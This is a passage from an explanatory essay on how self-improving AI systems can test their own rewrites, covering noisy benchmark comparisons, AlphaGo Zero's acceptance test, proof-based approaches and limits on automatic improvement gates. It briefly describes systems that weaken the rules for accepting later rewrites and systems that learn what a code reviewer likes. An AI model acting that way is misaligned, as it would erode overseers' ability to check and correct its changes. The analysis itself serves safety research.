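Small gaps lose little because the two versions are nearly equal, and large gaps lose little because mistakes are rare. The loss peaks in between, at a gap of about 0.75s, where it equals 0.17s. With 500 independent tasks per version and success rates near 50 percent, s is 3.16 points:

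| True gap, in percentage points | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected loss, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 49% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.38 |
| 2.4 | 22% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08% | 0.01 |

The expected loss is therefore at most about half a point, whatever the gap. If both versions run on the same 500 tasks and disagree on a quarter of them, the maximum falls to 0.38 points.

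This maximum shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of tasks, and keeping it below a tenth of a point takes about 29,000 evaluations in total. A procedure that must name a version within a tenth of a point of the best, with 95 percent confidence, needs at least about 4.2 million evaluations when the versions are tied. It needs so many more because it must limit how often it picks a version more than a tenth of a point below the best, even when that version is barely outside the margin.

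Whether extra testing pays for itself depends on how many tasks the chosen system will attempt. If two systems' success rates differ by one percentage point, a fixed test of 27,000 evaluations cuts the chance of choosing the worse one from 38 to 5 percent, which raises the expected success rate by a third of a point. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $5.73 per run, the additional 26,000 evaluations cost about $149,000. If each extra success is worth $10, the chosen system has to attempt about 4.6 million tasks to recover that cost.

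### When small losses add up or do lasting damage

Half a point is small for one decision, but a self-improving system makes many. In the earlier example where nine in ten candidates are harmful, always adopting the version that scores higher loses about 28 points over 100 candidates. Missing small gains also matters, because they add up, as they do in Stockfish. A hundred rewrites that each cut the cost of a task by 1 percent together cut it by 63 percent.

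Success rates can't grow this way for long, because gains on a score with a maximum have to shrink towards zero. A system that starts at 50 percent and makes 1,000 improvements gains at most 0.05 percentage points from each on average. Confirming every gain would take far too many evaluations, and skipping some would lose little performance. Gains can stay above a fixed size only if the maximum keeps rising. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, suggest that rewriting the software around a frozen model may expand what the system can achieve for a while, but they have not run the experiment they propose to test this.

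The loss formula also leaves out how long a mistake lasts. Choosing a version whose success rate is half a percentage point lower loses about five successes if a later comparison reverses the choice after 1,000 tasks. But a rewrite that deletes the previous version, or weakens the rule for accepting later rewrites, may be impossible to reverse. The loss then depends on everything the system does afterwards, so a half-point difference on today's benchmark is a poor guide to its size.

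An average score can also hide a rare but severe failure. Suppose a candidate solves one more task in every 100 than the current system, worth $1 each, but once in 10,000 runs it deletes a customer's files, at a cost of $1,000. The extra successes add one cent per run and the deletions cost ten, so the candidate is worse by nine cents per run. A 500-task benchmark has a 95 percent chance of containing no deletions. Ruling out a deletion rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 runs without one. A designer can accept a noisy comparison of success rates and still require a much longer test for this kind of failure.

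### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Two game-playing programs from DeepMind illustrate both choices. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used a test to decide which version of its neural network would generate the next training games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the test in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After every 1,000 training steps, the system saved a new network and played 400 games between it and the best network so far. The new network took over if it won more than 55 percent of the games, a margin the researchers chose to avoid selecting on noise alone.

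With 400 games, the binomial distribution gives these chances of winning at least 221:

| True chance of winning a game | Chance of passing the test |
| --- | --- |
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

If exactly 220 wins also counted as a pass, an equal player would pass 2.6 percent of the time, and a player that wins 52 percent of its games would pass 12 percent of the time. The test therefore rejected nearly all useless changes and most small improvements. By the lower bound, confirming that a 55 percent player is stronger takes at least about 424 games on average at 5 percent error, close to the number DeepMind used. Confirming a 52 percent player would take at least 2,650.

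Rejecting a small improvement did little harm because training continued from the latest network even if that network failed the test. Small gains could accumulate until a later network was strong enough to pass. The rule worked much like a batch test, although its purpose was to produce good training games rather than to certify each network.

The test also required few games relative to self-play. The three-day run used 700,000 training steps, so it produced about 700 networks. If each network played all 400 test games, testing took 280,000 games, compared with 4.9 million games of self-play. Testing each network over 2,650 games would have taken about 1.9 million games.

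Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped the test. Their program, AlphaZero, continually updated a single network and always used the latest version to generate games. It reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go, and beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. An equal player would win at least 60 of 100 games only about 3 percent of the time, so AlphaZero was probably stronger.

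The match can't show that removing the test made AlphaZero stronger. AlphaZero also trained on 21 million Go games instead of 4.9 million, used training batches twice as large, and generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips. It searched half as many positions per move during self-play and did not use the symmetries of the Go board. An experiment to measure the test's effect would have to keep all these things the same and repeat the training several times with and without the test.

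AlphaZero shows that a system can improve enormously without confirming each step, but its circumstances were favorable. Each update used 4,096 positions from games with known results, and DeepMind (2017) had described AlphaGo Zero's iterations as small improvements that led to ever stronger versions. By contrast, a language model that rewrites an agent's code may propose mostly useless or harmful changes. Further training could also correct a bad update to AlphaZero's network, and losing games in the meantime did no harm.

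Silver and colleagues still compared versions, but over longer intervals. They rated networks from different stages of training in a tournament, then played the final programs against outside opponents. Any system that skips individual tests can check its overall progress the same way.

### If the versions change during the test

The lower bounds apply only if each version's mean score stays fixed. At 1,000 runs a day, 42,400 evaluations take six weeks, during which the tasks or the underlying language model may change. If a tester runs all the incumbent's evaluations first and harder tasks then lower scores by two points, an equally good candidate will look two points worse. Alternating the versions or running them in pairs removes this error if the change affects both equally.

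A rewrite of an AI system could help with the current language model and hurt with its replacement. Evaluations run before the switch can then show which version was better at the time, but not which will be better afterwards. A related difficulty arises when an agent remembers earlier tasks, because its hundredth run may be better than its first. If the claim concerns long-term use, each sample has to be a whole sequence of tasks that starts with an empty memory. In both cases the tester needs more evidence than the simple formula implies, or has to settle for a narrower claim.

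### Knowledge that replaces evaluations

Other departures from the model reduce the number of evaluations needed. The bounds apply to procedures that guarantee a low probability of error for every possible pair of means. A laboratory with a long record of similar rewrites may not need that guarantee.

Suppose the record shows that the true gains of rewrites follow a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5 points and a standard deviation of 1 point. Before testing a new candidate, the laboratory already knows its gain as precisely as 10,000 evaluations would reveal it to someone with no such record. If the candidate then leads by 3 points on 500 independent tasks per version, Bayes' rule combines the two sources:

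(10 × (−0.5) + 1 × 3)/11 = −0.18 points.

The record has ten times the weight of the test because its variance is one tenth as large. The expected gain is still negative, so the laboratory should keep the incumbent. It would need a measured lead of more than 5 points to switch. This rule gives the best decisions on average if the record is accurate and the new candidate resembles the old ones. It gives no guarantee for an unusual rewrite, and the laboratory has to estimate the distribution from noisy scores.

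Reading the code can also provide evidence. Suppose 5 percent of candidates are improvements, and a reviewer is 19 times as likely to approve an improvement as any other candidate. Approval then raises the chance that a candidate is an improvement to 50 percent. Wald's test with 5 percent error limits requires the same factor of 19 to adopt a candidate, and it takes 53,000 evaluations on average when the gain is one point. A good reviewer could therefore replace a test of that length. But someone has to measure the reviewer's accuracy on changes with known effects, and that measurement may no longer hold if the system learns what the reviewer likes.

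A proof can save even more. If a rewrite only renames variables, and a tool proves that the two programs always give the same outputs, the gap is exactly zero, which sampling alone could never establish.

Partial proofs can also reduce the number of evaluations needed. Suppose a rewrite repairs a crash that occurs every time the incumbent attempts certain tasks, and an engineer proves that the program behaves identically on all the others. The candidate can't break a task, because the incumbent always fails the tasks that changed, so a single repaired task proves that the candidate is better. If the crash affects one task in 100 and the candidate solves all of those, a tester needs about 100 pairs on average to see the first repair, compared with a minimum of 306 for a tester who doesn't know that breakages are impossible. If the engineer can find a crashing task by reading the code, one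 run on that task is enough.

These savings are consistent with the lower bounds because, in each case, the proof or the record rules out some of the alternative scenarios that made the minimum number of evaluations so large.

### The dispute over proof and statistics

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post introducing a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, argues that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as edits to the code that represents or interprets a system's goals. The worry is that each modification might add an independent chance of disaster. With a billion modifications and a one-in-a-billion chance each time, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent. To keep the total below 1 percent, the chance for each modification would have to be below about 1 in 100 billion.

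Mathematical proof doesn't add this risk at each step, as independent tests do, because every theorem proved from true axioms is true. The post applies this argument only to certain kinds of self-modification, at least in the early stages, when the changes take place inside the predictable environment of a computer chip. It doesn't claim that proof could make an AI system absolutely safe.

In the discussion that followed, a defender of this view asked how any statistical test could limit the failure probability to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ on a general optimization problem without trying 10¹⁰⁰ examples. A critic replied that it depends on the claim, since far fewer samples can establish with that much confidence that two averages differ by at most 0.01.

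A test can make a claim about an average almost certain while providing hardly any information about very rare disasters. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the difference between two success rates to within one percentage point, with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, takes about 4.6 million evaluations. This number is manageable because it grows only with the logarithm of the error probability. But without further assumptions, showing that a version fails no more than once in 10¹⁰⁰ runs takes a number of runs proportional to 10¹⁰⁰.

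The defender would accept a statistical method that reached a failure probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but doubted that its assumptions would hold. The test cases would have to come from almost exactly the same distribution as the situations in which the system is later used, because even a tiny mismatch matters at that failure rate. The critic agreed that nobody can learn anything useful from samples of a problem with no structure, but pointed out that nobody could prove anything about such a problem either.

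The critic also suggested using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. Suppose a quantity between 0 and 1 measures how safe the system is, and reaching 0 means permanent disaster. If no modification lowers the quantity's expected value, that expected value stays at or above the starting value. Because the quantity can't exceed 1, the chance of avoiding disaster is also at least the starting value. A system that starts at 0.99 has at most a 1 percent chance of disaster, however many modifications it makes. The betting tests use the same kind of argument to limit false acceptances over an unlimited number of checks.

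Another participant objected that this mostly restates the problem, since nobody had defined the quantity or explained how to ensure that its expected value never fell. That objection still seems strong. An error budget usefully limits the chance of ever adopting a candidate with a lower average score, but a candidate with a higher average can still cause a disaster. To guard against that, the designer would need a measure that reliably includes the disaster and evidence from the conditions in which the system will work.

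Proof has its own difficulties. An agent that approves a successor because the successor acts only on what it can prove must trust the successor's proofs. By Löb's theorem, however, a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The agent therefore can't give general approval to a successor that uses the same system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this obstacle but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski's *Understanding Trust* later sketched basic results for agents that maximize expected utility. These results concern theoretical agents and don't provide a way to prove that a particular rewrite of a coding agent is safe.

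### What no automatic gate can decide

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved a limit that no amount of testing can remove. No automatic gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else across all the programs that anyone could write.

The proof uses a simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate, which it uses to work out whether the gate will accept it. It outputs 0 if the gate will accept it and 1 if the gate will not. The candidate is therefore an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

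Searching for one good candidate instead of judging them all doesn't help, because a second theorem shows that no search procedure can always finish, never return a non-improvement, and always find an improvement if the list of proposals contains one. Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate used coin flips and erred at most a third of the time on every candidate, a computer could run through all the possible flips and take the majority answer, which would produce a gate of the kind already proved impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the candidate it fails on harder to find, but that candidate still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human.

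These results apply to programs with no time limit. An ordinary benchmark stops each run after a set time, and Moser and colleagues show that this makes the problem solvable. If the gate has a limited number of proposals and a time limit for producing and running each one, it can try them all. The self-referring candidate fails because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than its time limit. In their model each program gives a definite result, so one run is enough. For agents with random results, the gate still needs the number of repeated evaluations given by best-arm theory.

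The guarantee then covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Accepted updates | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too late | Tasks solved altogether |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
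| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast but leaves the system unable to solve another task. A user who needs quick answers would welcome these updates, but a user who can wait loses half of the solved tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which can reveal this loss when repeated runs under the same limit cannot.

If its proof system is sound, a gate that accepts only proven improvements needs no time limit to avoid false acceptances, but it has to miss infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a candidate beats a program with a score of 0 requires proving that the old program will never output 1, even if it runs forever. No fixed proof system can prove this for every program that never outputs 1. The Gödel machine has this limitation, and a designer who wants to use more of the available improvements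 has to rely partly on tests or human judgement.
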